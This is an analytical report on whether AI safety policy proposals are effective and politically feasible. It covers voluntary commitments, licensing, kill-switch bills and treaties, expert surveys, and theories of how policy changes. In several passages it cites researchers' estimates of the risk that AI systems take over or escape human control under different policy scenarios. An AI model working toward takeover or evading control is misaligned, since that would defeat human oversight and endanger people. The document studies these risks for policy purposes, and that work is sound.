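# Political feasibility and effectiveness of AI safety policy proposals

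## The measures proposed, and what effectiveness and feasibility mean

AI safety policy consists of the laws, international agreements and company commitments that aim to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Most of it concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the few companies that build them. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) names cyberattacks, the misuse of AI to make biological weapons, and loss of human control over AI systems. Legislators, researchers and AI companies have proposed many measures against these harms, from a company's promise to test its models to a treaty that would halt the development of frontier models.

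Strict proposals have seldom become law. A common explanation is that legislatures are least willing to pass the measures that would do the most good. That may be true, but it combines a claim about how well a measure works with a claim about how likely it is to be adopted, and the evidence for the two claims comes from different sources.

### The measures, from mildest to strictest

The mildest measure is a voluntary commitment, such as a company's promise to test each model for dangerous abilities before release. It requires no legislation and reduces risk to the extent that the company keeps its word. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, see room for such action because private firms do most frontier research, and that research moves faster than regulators do. But a company can change its mind. In 2023 OpenAI published an account of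 its approach to frontier risk that assigned part of the work to its Superalignment team. That team no longer existed when Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025) reviewed the account in *AI Governance at the Frontier*.

Transparency measures produce information but give nobody the power to stop a model. In a published safety framework, a developer states which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them, so that outsiders can check whether it does what it said. Incident reporting alerts a government to failures while there is still time to correct them. Whistleblower protection shields employees who disclose what their employer would rather keep quiet, which makes it harder for developers to falsify the documents they publish.

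In an independent audit, an outside examiner checks whether what a company says about itself is true. How strict an audit rule is depends on what happens to a company that fails. The rule comes close to licensing if the company may not release its model, but it is only a transparency measure with better information if the sole result is a bad report.

Liability makes developers pay for harm after they cause it, and the prospect of paying gives them a financial reason to prevent it. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends strict liability for some AI harms, so that victims need not prove negligence. It also recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses and larger punitive damages for catastrophes that no insurer would cover.

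Licensing, or approval before release, lets a regulator hold back a model that it judges too dangerous. It is the first strict measure on the list. A strict measure is a binding rule that can stop or delay the building or release of a model. In one version, a developer would need a government licence for any training run above a set amount of computation, and cloud companies would refuse to host a run without one. A related Senate draft of September 2026 would place a duty of care on AI firms, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (known as preemption), according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

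Shutdown powers deal with a model that turns out to be dangerous once it is running. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill of July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) noted that the Secretary could do this only in certain emergencies.

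A cap on computing power, or an outright pause, would slow the growth of AI capabilities and give safety research time to catch up. Computing power is attractive to regulate because so few firms supply it. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) puts Nvidia's share of AI chip design at 80 to 95% and TSMC's share of advanced chip production at about 90%, while a single Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the leading factories use. The main objection, according to the same paper, is that a cap becomes less effective as developers learn to do more with less computing power. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled in September 2026 goes further than a pause and would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

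The proposals extend as far as a verified international agreement, which would apply a limit in every country able to build frontier models and let each government check that the others comply. These checks matter because a government that fears a rival is cheating has a reason to cheat too.

This order reflects how much power each measure gives over a model, and more power does not necessarily bring more benefit. Narayanan and colleagues compared five American proposals, from industry, civil society, academia, a state legislature and Congress, and found no consensus on which techniques reduce risk most.

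### Effectiveness and three kinds of feasibility

The effectiveness of a measure is how much it would reduce the risk if a government adopted and enforced it. A convenient unit is the percentage point. For example, a measure that lowered the chance of a catastrophe over some period from 10% to 8% would have an effectiveness of two points. Nobody has measured this for AI, so all estimates rest on judgement.

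Effectiveness also depends on the kind of harm. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that prevention is most valuable where harm is fast or irreversible, because a remedy would come too late, but that it requires a regulator to predict the harm and may restrict much harmless activity. Incident reporting, by contrast, lets society learn from harm, but only after someone has suffered it. Curl and Rozenshtein also write that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity. A moderate rule with good monitoring could therefore deter more than a severe one that companies expect to evade.

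Feasibility can be technical, administrative or political. Technical feasibility is whether anyone can carry out the measure at all. Administrative feasibility is whether an agency has the legal authority, expertise and budget to run it. A licensing law, for example, achieves little if no one in the licensing office can evaluate a model. Political feasibility is the chance that a given body adopts the measure within a given time.

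A measure can be technically feasible but politically difficult, or the reverse, and sometimes one kind of feasibility can substitute for the other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how governments could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. Chips could prove their location by how quickly they respond to servers around the world, but that would probably require chips with better protection against tampering. The great majority of the methods reviewed need years of research before anyone could use them. Physical inspection needs almost no research, and inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras in data centres immediately, but governments would have to be willing to let foreign inspectors in. A treaty signed soon would therefore rely on methods that are technically easy but politically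 difficult, and progress in engineering could reduce the political difficulty.

Political scientists have long complained that "politically infeasible" is vague. Majone (1975), in *On the notion of political feasibility*, argued that analysts who use the phrase should be able to name the constraint responsible. He sorted the constraints into limited political resources, limits on how a policy may distribute its costs and benefits, and the rules of the institutions involved. An AI licensing bill, for example, might fail because its sponsors have used their influence on something else, because its costs fall on a few companies that have strong reasons to fight it, or because it needs more than a simple majority in the Senate. A single low probability of passage doesn't distinguish these cases, which call for different responses.

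Feasibility also depends on who is acting, where and when. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Political Feasibility*, define it roughly as what people could bring about. Jewell and Cherp (2019), in *On the political feasibility of climate change mitigation pathways*, turn this account into three questions about what is feasible, when and where it is feasible, and for whom. To answer the third, they compare the costs an actor would face with its capacity to bear them. Germany had a large coal industry and fairly new power stations, which made giving up coal expensive, yet its government negotiated an exit and committed more than €40 billion to the affected communities. A poorer or weaker state with the same power stations might have been unable to do so. Jewell and Cherp also warn against mistaking desirability for feasibility by assuming that governments will find the will to adopt a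 policy because it is beneficial.

A statement such as "licensing is infeasible" is therefore incomplete without a jurisdiction and a timeframe. The probability that Congress will adopt licensing before 2029 is separate from the probability that the California legislature will do so next year or that the European Union will do so within a decade, and a crisis could change any of these probabilities.

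### Putting the two together

Climate researchers have already combined these quantities. Nielsen, Stern and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Climate Change Mitigation Analysis*, objected that studies of emission cuts focused on technology and cost and gave too little attention to whether anyone would adopt the policies. They proposed multiplying three terms. The first is technical potential, such as the emissions that would be avoided if electric vehicles replaced all conventional ones. The second is the likelihood that a government or company adopts a policy to achieve this and implements it properly. The third is how far the people the policy targets respond as intended.

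For AI safety measures it helps to split adoption from what happens afterwards, and to count the companies' response as part of the effect:

expected risk reduction = chance of adoption × chance of survival and enforcement × effect if enforced

The first term is political feasibility and the last is effectiveness. The middle term is easy to forget, but it has mattered often in the short history of AI rules. Curl and Rozenshtein note that Colorado delayed the start date of its law on algorithmic discrimination, federal courts blocked election-deepfake laws in Hawaii and California, and the Trump administration repealed an executive order by President Biden that included reporting duties for large computing clusters.

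An invented example shows how the terms interact. Suppose a transparency rule has a 60% chance of adoption and an 80% chance of then surviving and being properly enforced, in which case it would cut the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points. A licensing rule has a 2% chance of adoption and a 50% chance of then lasting, but would cut the risk by 20 points.

| Invented case | Adoption | Survival and enforcement | Effect if enforced | Expected reduction |
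|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency rule | 60% | 80% | 2 points | 0.96 points |
| Licensing rule, no crisis | 2% | 50% | 20 points | 0.20 points |
| Licensing rule, 30% chance of a crisis | 13.4% | 50% | 20 points | 1.34 points |

Without a crisis, the transparency rule has almost five times the expected effect of the licensing rule, even though its effect if adopted is only a tenth of the size. If there is a 30% chance of a crisis, and a crisis would raise licensing's chance of adoption to 40%, then licensing's overall chance becomes 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 40%, or 13.4%, and its expected effect is the larger of the two. Such a crisis would open what political scientists call a policy window, a short period in which a proposal that normally could not pass has a real chance.

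The reversal is fairly fragile. With these numbers, the two rules tie when the chance of a crisis is 20%. A crisis would probably help the transparency rule too, but not enough to change the ranking. If it raised that rule's chance of adoption to 90%, the rule would be worth 1.10 points, compared with 1.34 for licensing. The quality of crisis legislation matters more. If a hastily passed licensing law had only a 25% chance of lasting, licensing would fall to 0.74 points and the transparency rule would lead again. The ranking therefore depends on how likely a crisis is, how far it would move legislators, and whether laws made in a crisis last.

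The formula also treats each measure as independent of the others. A legislature can pass both rules, and passing one may change the odds of the other. Nielsen and colleagues describe such spillovers in both directions. In one study, people who learned about technologies for removing carbon from the air became less supportive of other climate policies. In other cases, success in one place has encouraged imitation in another. By analogy, a transparency law might satisfy the demand for action and leave licensing without support, or it might create the agency and records that a licensing system would need. The formula can't be used to predict which will happen, and people who disagree about strategy often disagree about this.

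### Where a bill can stop

Opponents can stop a bill in the US Congress by winning at any one stage. A bill goes first to a committee, and most get no further, because the committee can decline to take them up. In the Senate, opponents can then filibuster a bill, which keeps debate open, and ending debate on most legislation takes 60 of the 100 votes. The House and the Senate must pass the same text. If the president vetoes it, it becomes law only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

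The Senate's 60-vote threshold is a serious obstacle even for a party that has just won an election. Democrats will hold 56 seats in the incoming Senate, and the political scientist Jonathan Bernstein, in Political Wire's *The End of the Filibuster* (2026), expects Lisa Murkowski to be almost the only Republican who might join them on most bills. With her vote, they would still be three short. AI bills may not follow that pattern, since the AI Kill Switch Act is sponsored by a Democrat, Ted Lieu, and a Republican, Nathaniel Moran.

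The threshold is a Senate rule, and senators can change it. Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026) reported in August that President Trump had urged Republican senators to abolish the filibuster to pass a voter ID bill. Democrats are considering five approaches to reform, according to Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026), but they disagree, and the president's veto could make even a sweeping change useless until 2029. An estimate of what Congress might pass in 2027 may therefore be a poor guide to what it might pass in 2029.

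State legislatures face fewer obstacles. Most pass ordinary bills by a simple majority, subject to the governor's veto, and a state law can bind any company that does business in the state. Curl and Rozenshtein count more than 1,200 AI bills introduced in state legislatures in 2025 and almost 150 enacted, on subjects from deepfakes to rogue AI. States can impose reporting duties, audits and liability, and in principle licensing too. They cannot make treaties or control exports, and Congress can preempt their laws.

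In the European Union, with few exceptions, only the European Commission, the Union's executive, can propose a regulation. The elected European Parliament and the Council, in which the member governments vote, then amend the draft and must agree on a single text, usually after closed negotiations with the Commission. The Council normally needs the votes of 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the Union's population, so four or more governments that together represent over 35% of the population can block a measure. No president can veto the result, and once in force it applies directly in every member state. The same licensing rule would thus depend on the Commission's willingness to propose it in the EU, and on the support of a committee chair and 60 senators in the United States.

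## Expert surveys of which measures would work and which could pass

Testing whether the most effective measures are the hardest to pass requires the same people to rate each measure for both effectiveness and political feasibility, so that the two rankings can be compared. Few researchers have collected both ratings. Most surveys of AI experts cover only effectiveness or what companies should do, not political feasibility.

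### Two panels that considered both questions

For the United States, the closest thing to a test is a study RAND published in March 2026. In January and February 2025, Romanosky and colleagues asked 24 US-based experts how desirable and how feasible 11 categories of law and policy were. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire separately, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers in the next round.

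The panel found voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the most promising categories. The incentives could include a legal safe harbour protecting researchers from lawsuits when they test a model in good faith. It ranked mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government-imposed restrictions on actors last. The experts thought it unlikely that the federal government would adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years, and they became more doubtful about the feasibility of most categories as the rounds went on.

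The stricter measures are at the bottom of this ranking, as the premise predicts. But "promising" combines two judgements, whether a measure is a good idea and whether it can pass, and a category can come last for either reason or both. The ranking supports the premise only if the experts thought mandatory audits would do a lot of good and marked them down because of the politics. RAND's summary describes most categories as uncertain in both desirability and feasibility, which suggests that the strict ones did poorly on both.

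ThinkTankWeekly, a website that condenses think-tank reports, summarizes Romanosky and colleagues differently. In its account, the experts considered nearly all the categories desirable and doubted only whether they were feasible in the current political environment. It also gives the panel size as 16, perhaps because only 16 of the 24 experts completed all three rounds. If this account is right, the strict measures rated poorly mainly on feasibility, and the study supports the premise fairly well. But according to RAND's wording, which deserves more weight, the panel was pessimistic about strict measures and did not clearly regard them as the most effective.

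RAND suggests that decision-makers focus on the more promising categories that can go ahead without the federal government, and this advice also helps to explain the ranking. Companies can adopt voluntary standards and reward people who report flaws without waiting for Congress, whereas a national audit requirement needs a federal law. A panel that expects little from Congress will therefore favour voluntary measures even if it thinks they would achieve less.

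In 2024, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues invited 203 people from EU institutions, universities, think tanks and industry to take part in a two-round study, reported in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025). Twenty-two people answered the first questionnaire and 19 the second, or 29 different people in all. In the first round, respondents used a five-point scale to rate eight statements about the future of AI governance, separately for how probable and how desirable each was.

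Of the experts who answered, 86% thought it desirable that strong instruments of global AI governance, such as treaties or international bodies, would exist by the end of the decade, and 28% thought it likely. Fewer (48%) thought it desirable that governments would severely restrict the development of ever larger models within a few years because of safety concerns, while 24% thought it undesirable. As for likelihood, 46% thought such restrictions unlikely and another 41% chose the middle of the scale. The experts also wanted more citizen participation than they expected to get. Ojanen and colleagues call this a "desirability-probability gap".

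The premise requires more desirable measures to be less likely, and a gap of this sort doesn't show that. If the experts had put every measure's probability 50 points below its desirability, the most desirable measure would still be the most likely one. In the European results, the panel rated global governance as both more desirable and more likely than severe limits on large models. Two statements with different deadlines aren't enough to test the premise, but this is the survey's only direct comparison of strict measures, and if anything it is evidence against it.

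The two panels disagreed most clearly about voluntary measures. The American experts put voluntary safety standards in their top two, while 80% of the European experts rejected the idea that the EU should keep relying on industry self-regulation through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice. One European respondent pointed to Britain, where AI companies had promised early access to their models for testing but, according to the respondent, had not provided it.

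Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences between EU and American law. The EU had just adopted its AI Act, so its experts could compare self-regulation with a binding law. Their main concern was enforcement, and 84% considered resources for the European AI Office and national authorities important to keeping the rules effective as the technology changed. The American panel was judging measures in a country with no comparable federal law and little prospect of one, where a voluntary standard can be the best option available even if it would be a poor substitute for the law in the EU.

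### Surveys that left politics out

The evidence on effectiveness is broader. In a 2024 survey, 76 specialists judged how well each of 27 measures would reduce four large-scale risks from general-purpose AI. Their fields ranged from AI safety and critical infrastructure to chemical and biological weapons. The highest-rated measure was reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, which 70 to 91% agreed would be effective, depending on the risk. For third-party audits before a model's release, 62 to 87% agreed. For every measure, at least 91% of the experts said it was technically feasible.

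The experts thought someone could assemble the auditors, model access and tests needed to audit a model before release, but they were not asked whether a legislature would compel a company to submit to such an audit.

The technical ratings could not have revealed a trade-off between effectiveness and feasibility, because nearly everyone rated every measure feasible. A trade-off could only show up if people considered some measures feasible and others not.

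These ratings show that most experts don't think engineering is the main obstacle. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes a similar point about AI companies. He thinks people now know of about 40 fairly easy steps that would deal with much of the risk from misaligned AI, but that the companies have the time or will to take far fewer of them than he once expected.

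Governments can be just as slow to adopt cheap and modest measures, so strictness is only one of the things that make a measure hard to pass. For example, firms that make synthetic DNA to order could check each order for dangerous sequences, which would make it harder to turn an AI system's advice into a biological weapon. Specialists have recommended these checks for years, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned them. The checks cost relatively little, but they were still not compulsory in the United States in mid-2026.

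*New Survey*, published in 2023 by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, reports the views of 51 experts on 50 practices that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence might follow. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, ran the survey. At least 98% of the experts agreed that companies should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities and commission third-party audits. On average across the 50 practices, 85.2% agreed and 4.6% disagreed.

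The order of the list shows little sign that experts preferred mild practices to demanding ones:

| Practice for companies | Rank out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Commission third-party audits before release | 3 |
| Report safety incidents to governments and other companies | 10 |
| Pause development if sufficiently dangerous capabilities appear | 16 |
| Publish a strategy for keeping systems safe | 18 |
| Publish the results of internal risk assessments | 22 |
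| Register large training runs with a government | 43 |
| Notify a government before releasing a powerful model | 46 |

Pausing, the most drastic of these practices, ranked above publishing a safety strategy, while simply notifying a government ranked near the bottom. The differences are small, since even the lowest-ranked practice had more support than opposition. The pause is also one a company would impose on itself. Someone can agree that a company should stop when it finds a dangerous capability without wanting an official to have the power to order it to.

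Employees of the AI companies were the most favourable group, with an average agreement of 1.54 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics. The companies themselves may not welcome laws requiring these practices, because Schuett and colleagues selected people for their knowledge of safety and governance, and such people may have little influence over what their employers tell legislators. The companies have also not adopted all these practices voluntarily. SaferAI, which grades companies' risk management, had given no company more than 35% by mid-2026, and calculated that a company copying the best practice of every rival would reach 59%.

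### The ratings side by side

The table can show where the evidence points in opposite directions, but it can't be used to calculate a correlation because the surveys differ in their panels, questions and countries.

| Measure | Would it help, or is it desirable? | Could it pass? | The two ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits | 62–87% in the 2024 survey called them effective | Romanosky and colleagues: mandatory audits among the least promising | Opposed |
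| Incident reporting and disclosure | 70–91% in the 2024 survey called reporting and sharing effective | Romanosky and colleagues: incentives to disclose among the most promising | Agree |
| Global treaties or bodies | Ojanen and colleagues: 86% desirable | Same panel: 28% likely by the end of the decade | Opposed |
| Severe limits on larger models | Ojanen and colleagues: 48% desirable | Same panel: 46% unlikely, 41% neutral | Unclear, because opinion on desirability was divided |
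| Voluntary standards and self-regulation | Ojanen and colleagues: 80% against continued reliance | Romanosky and colleagues: among the most promising | Opposed |

Three of the five rows fit the premise that effective measures are harder to pass. Experts value audits and treaties but expect political trouble, while self-regulation is easy to arrange but distrusted by the European panel. Incident reporting is the important exception. It ranked first for effectiveness in the 2024 survey, and its nearest equivalent ranked first with RAND's panel, so a legislature could start with a measure that is effective without being politically difficult.

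Experts consider several valuable measures politically difficult, but the survey data don't show that more effective measures are generally harder to pass. Only two of the rows compare ratings from a single panel, and one of those is unclear.

Compulsion seems to explain the pattern better than effectiveness does. RAND's panel placed voluntary safety standards near the top and mandatory ones near the bottom. The same distinction may explain the conflict over audits, since GovAI's experts approved of audits that companies commission themselves, whereas RAND's category covered audits that governments require. Compulsion often makes a measure more effective because it binds the companies least inclined to cooperate, which gives the premise some support. But binding rules can meet very different levels of resistance, because mandatory incident reporting burdens a company much less than a mandatory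 halt does.

The Center for AI Policy was more optimistic about audits than the RAND panel. In March 2025, weeks after the panel finished, the Center's *The Elite Eight* (2025) listed eight proposals as both impactful and feasible. The first would require independent experts to evaluate every new model above a certain level of capability before its release. The Center was an advocacy group that wanted this policy, so its optimism is weak evidence. Still, an Illinois law of July 2026 has since made annual audits compulsory for large frontier developers. The law doesn't show that the panel was wrong, because the panel was most pessimistic about the federal government and RAND thought progress might come from the states.

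### How much weight the panels can bear

The panels are small. Each European question was answered by 21 or 22 people, which would give a margin of error of 15 to 21 percentage points if they had been a random sample. The difference between the 86% who wanted global governance and the 28% who expected it exceeds that margin. But global governance and severe limits on models were close enough in likelihood that their order could easily change with another panel.

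The samples were not random either. Only about one in nine of the experts Ojanen and colleagues invited answered the first questionnaire, and only two of those who did worked in industry. Respondents ranked the danger that regulation would hold back innovation last among the main issues in AI governance, which the researchers think may reflect who was on the panel. For comparison, they cite an earlier Delphi study by Stahl and colleagues, in which formal regulation was among the least popular ways to deal with the ethical problems of AI. In the GovAI survey, 11 of the 33 participants who agreed to be named worked at Google DeepMind.

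The surveys also draw on overlapping groups of people. Jessica Newman and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh took part in the 2023 GovAI survey and are listed as authors on a large 2026 MIT study, as is Elie Alhajjar, who wrote the RAND study with two others. Many of the MIT study's authors also served on its panel. Agreement between the surveys is therefore weaker confirmation than if each had consulted a separate group.

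Experts may also struggle to predict which measures could pass, because someone who understands how models fail may know little about how senators bargain for votes. RAND's experts answered around the start of President Trump's second term, when hopes for federal regulation were low, and experts' views of what is feasible can change with the government. None of these surveys shows whether the ratings would have been the same after a serious accident.

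Finally, a measure can be effective without being desirable. A ban on training frontier models might greatly reduce the chance of losing control of them and still be undesirable to someone who puts more weight on the benefits of AI. One of the European experts commented that safety was too narrow a concern on its own, and that the concentration of power was the major risk. Someone with that view could rate severe limits on models as undesirable without doubting that they would work.

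Experts' views on feasibility can also affect their desirability ratings. Several of the European experts stressed citizen participation in their written comments, but the panel ranked it last among priorities. Ojanen and colleagues suggest that doubts about feasibility may be the reason. If experts rate a measure lower because they think it will never happen, a survey will understate how much they value it, and the desirability and feasibility rankings will look more alike than they should.

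### The case for a steep trade-off

Some people who work on AI risk believe the trade-off is much steeper than these surveys suggest, because the measures likely to pass would leave most of the danger in place. The MIT study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), offers some indirect support. It surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks over the following five years. It defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, a loss that a single very destructive hurricane can cause.

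The experts estimated the probability of catastrophe from each of the 24 risks under two scenarios. Under business as usual, in which organisations and governments continue what they already do and add no further measures specific to AI, the panel put 18 risks above 10%, with dangerous capabilities in AI systems highest at 21.5%. Under "pragmatic mitigations", five were above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. All 24 stayed above 5%.

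These answers suggest that practical measures would reduce risk substantially but still leave a lot of it. The fall is larger than someone who sees a steep trade-off between feasibility and effectiveness might expect. Competition between AI developers and between states started at 16.6% and was not among the five risks that remained above 10%, although a race is the problem for which people most often propose a treaty. Weapons and dangerous capabilities, which are central to most strict proposals, did remain above 10%. Saeri and colleagues asked about risks rather than individual measures and included no scenario with strict rules, so their results don't show how much more such rules would achieve. They also caution that the figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

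The study suggests why effective measures might be hard to pass. The experts thought that AI users and the general public were most exposed to harm, and that AI developers and governments were most responsible for preventing it. Peter Slattery, who co-wrote the study, told MIT Sloan that competition leaves laboratories and governments with "limited incentives to slow down", so laws and treaties may become necessary. But the same competition would lead them to resist a law or treaty that slowed them down, so binding rules may be hardest to pass where voluntary restraint fails.

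Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has tried to estimate how much overcoming this resistance would reduce the risk that AI systems take over. He describes a range of futures that differ in how hard the world tries to control AI. In Plan D, which is close to the present, perhaps ten people inside each company work on implementing safety measures. In Plan A, governments reach a strong international agreement, enforce it and slow development down. He put the risk of takeover at about 45% under Plan D and about 7% under Plan A.

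This is one person's judgement. Greenblatt has since raised his estimate for Plan A to about 19%, which reduces the benefit to 58%. That is still a very large effect, but a change of 12 percentage points shows that the evidence only loosely constrains the estimate.

Others have estimated the chance that anything like Plan A will happen. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a future in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, and calls the plan a recommendation rather than a prediction, though "plausible enough to aim for". The project gives the plan or something similar a 5 to 20% chance, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarised an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the plan is carried out. Greenblatt took part in the project, so its figures are not independent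 of his.

He thinks the plan is unlikely because it would be hard to get two rival governments to want such an agreement, not because it would be hard to verify. In his account, about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare to each other, and the monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of a new one. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the scenario seems to assume political leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028, even though most politicians regard AI and China as unrelated issues.

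With Greenblatt's revised figures, Plan A would lower the risk of takeover by 26 percentage points. If it currently has a 5 to 20% chance of happening with proper enforcement, the expected reduction is roughly 1.3 to 5.2 points. A reporting law that was certain to pass would have to lower the same risk by 1.3 points to match the bottom of that range. None of the surveys includes an estimate of how much a reporting law would lower the risk, so they can't settle which of the two deserves more effort. That also depends on how much campaigning could raise the chance of either one.

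Greenblatt's figures are weaker evidence for the premise than they appear. He ranked his scenarios by how much political will each involves, so the safest one needs the most will because of how he built the scale. Part of the benefit comes from the extra time a slowdown provides and from how seriously companies and governments use that time. A legislature could pass a strict law without that seriousness and gain much less.

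Kokotajlo also recommends steps between Plan D and Plan A, some of them much milder than a treaty. They include limits on how much computing power companies may use for research, chip tracking, protection for whistleblowers and more AI expertise in government. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

As with the invented licensing rule, a probability of 5 to 20% averages over futures with and without a crisis, so the chance of such an agreement in an ordinary year could be much lower than 5%.

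## Two theories of how policy changes

An estimate that averages over calm years and crises is of limited use without an explanation of what a crisis changes. Political scientists have two well-known theories about this. John Kingdon's multiple-streams theory explains how a particular proposal gets its chance. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's punctuated-equilibrium theory explains why policy barely changes for years and then changes a lot at once. Both began as studies of the US federal government.

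### Kingdon's three streams

Kingdon set out his theory in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which draws on 247 interviews with congressional staff, civil servants, lobbyists and others who worked on health and transport policy in the late 1970s. He found that the steps of policymaking in Washington happened separately, and often in a different order from the textbook sequence, in which politicians notice a problem, officials prepare options and the politicians choose the best one. He started from the "garbage can" model of Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen (1972). In that model, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), problems, solutions, participants and opportunities to decide often exist independently and combine unpredictably.

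The problem stream contains the matters that compete for officials' attention. Kingdon distinguished a condition, which people put up with, from a problem, which they think the government should do something about. Indicators, focusing events and feedback can turn a condition into a problem. An indicator is a number that people track, such as a death rate or a count of cyberattacks. Many changes in indicators prompt no action. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity* points out that interest groups and agencies use them to promote policies they already prefer. A focusing event is a sudden, rare and harmful event that the public and policymakers learn of at the same time. Feedback is evidence about how an existing policy is working. If a developer broke its own published safety framework, for example, news of the breach would be feedback on the law that required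 the framework.

How people classify a problem also affects which solutions they consider. Kingdon's example was transport for disabled people. Officials who saw it as a transport problem favoured special van services, while those who saw it as a civil rights problem wanted lifts and ramps throughout the ordinary system, at far greater cost. Similarly, people can treat an AI-assisted cyberattack as a failure of network security or as a failure to control AI models, and licensing looks relevant only to people who take the second view.

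In the policy stream, specialists such as researchers, academics, congressional staff, budget analysts and interest group staff develop proposals. In the extracts on the University of Utah's *Garbage Can* page, Kingdon compares their ideas to molecules in a "primeval soup" that bump into each other and combine. The work can take years, and much of it starts without a particular problem in mind. During that time, specialists also give speeches, circulate drafts and introduce bills to make an idea familiar before anyone needs it, which Kingdon calls "softening up".

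The politics stream consists of the national mood, the balance of organised interests, and who holds office. An election can change it overnight while the problem and the proposals stay the same. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) note in *Multiple streams analysis* that in many cases only a change of government or of the balance of power in Congress gives policymakers enough motive to act.

### How specialists filter out strict measures

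Most proposals never reach a vote. Those that survive among specialists tend to meet five criteria, which Cairney and Zahariadis take from Kingdon's book. Specialists have to think the proposal would work in practice, fits their values and has a tolerable cost. They also have to expect the public to accept it and elected politicians to be receptive. Proposals that cost too much often come back in a scaled-down version.

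Only the first criterion has much to do with effectiveness, and a small measure that works meets it as easily as a large one. The other four favour measures that impose few burdens. A licensing rule costs more than a reporting rule, conflicts with more people's views about how far government should control private research, and creates more opposition to the politicians who support it. Specialists therefore tend to drop or dilute strict measures before any legislator has to take a position on them.

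If that is right, the absence of a vote on licensing is weak evidence of how members of Congress would vote. The members of RAND's expert panel also resemble the specialists in Kingdon's account, so their doubts about mandatory audits may make audits harder to pass as well as predict that difficulty. A congressional aide who hears from every expert that a measure can't pass has little reason to draft it.

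Early American AI policy offers some evidence of this filter. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) analysed 63 federal AI strategy documents from 2016 to 2020. The documents discussed ethics at length in their broad aims, but seldom turned those aims into specific proposals. Privacy did better than most ethical concerns, perhaps because engineers could offer technical fixes for it. Schiff suggests that broader aims, such as reducing inequality, conflicted with prevailing American values. He presents these explanations as preliminary, and the documents predate most of the debate about frontier AI. They show that ethical aims can stall at this stage, but not how often strict safety measures do.

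The filter can also delay a measure without blocking it. In Zahariadis's research on privatisation in Britain, a single government with a strong motive to sell state industries found telecoms technically easier to sell than rail. Telecoms was sold first, and rail followed about a decade later. The filter doesn't stop individual politicians from introducing whatever proposals they like, as Senator Sanders did with his proposed ban on superintelligence. But Kingdon was interested in the proposals that people in government take seriously, and most bills are not among them.

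### How a window opens and closes

A policy window opens when a problem becomes pressing or when the politics change. Some windows are predictable, such as the start of a new administration or the expiry of a law that Congress must renew, while others, including those that follow disasters, are not. Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows* lists the usual reasons a window closes: people think they have dealt with the problem, they conclude that nothing will happen, the crisis passes, a key person leaves, or no single proposal emerges.

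In Kingdon's theory, policy entrepreneurs use a window to join a proposal to a problem. They are people or groups who invest time and reputation in this work, and they need a claim to be heard, political connections and persistence. One of his cases was the health maintenance organisation, which provides care for a fixed fee paid in advance. Prepaid group practices had existed for decades when the Nixon administration began looking for a way to control medical costs. The physician Paul Ellwood, who already had the idea when the search began, presented them to federal officials as the answer in 1970, and Congress passed a law to support them in 1973.

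Timing matters because attention shifts faster than people can draft policy. Cairney (2017) warns in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* that by the time attention turns to a problem, it is too late to produce a new solution. Some AI safety advocates have adopted this reasoning. One of them, gabsherm, argues in *The Pre-Positioning Problem* that the content of American crisis laws comes almost entirely from proposals that existed before the crisis. The examples are the 2008 bank rescue, the surveillance powers that followed the attacks of September 2001, and a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, which drew on recommendations that a government commission had published nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public.

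In all three examples, as gabsherm acknowledges, the proposal came through relationships inside government, so they don't show that an outside group could do the same. A law also passed in all three cases. Comparing them with crises in which a prepared proposal failed would better show how much preparation helps. The proposal that was ready after SolarWinds was a duty to report, so in that case preparation led to a transparency measure.

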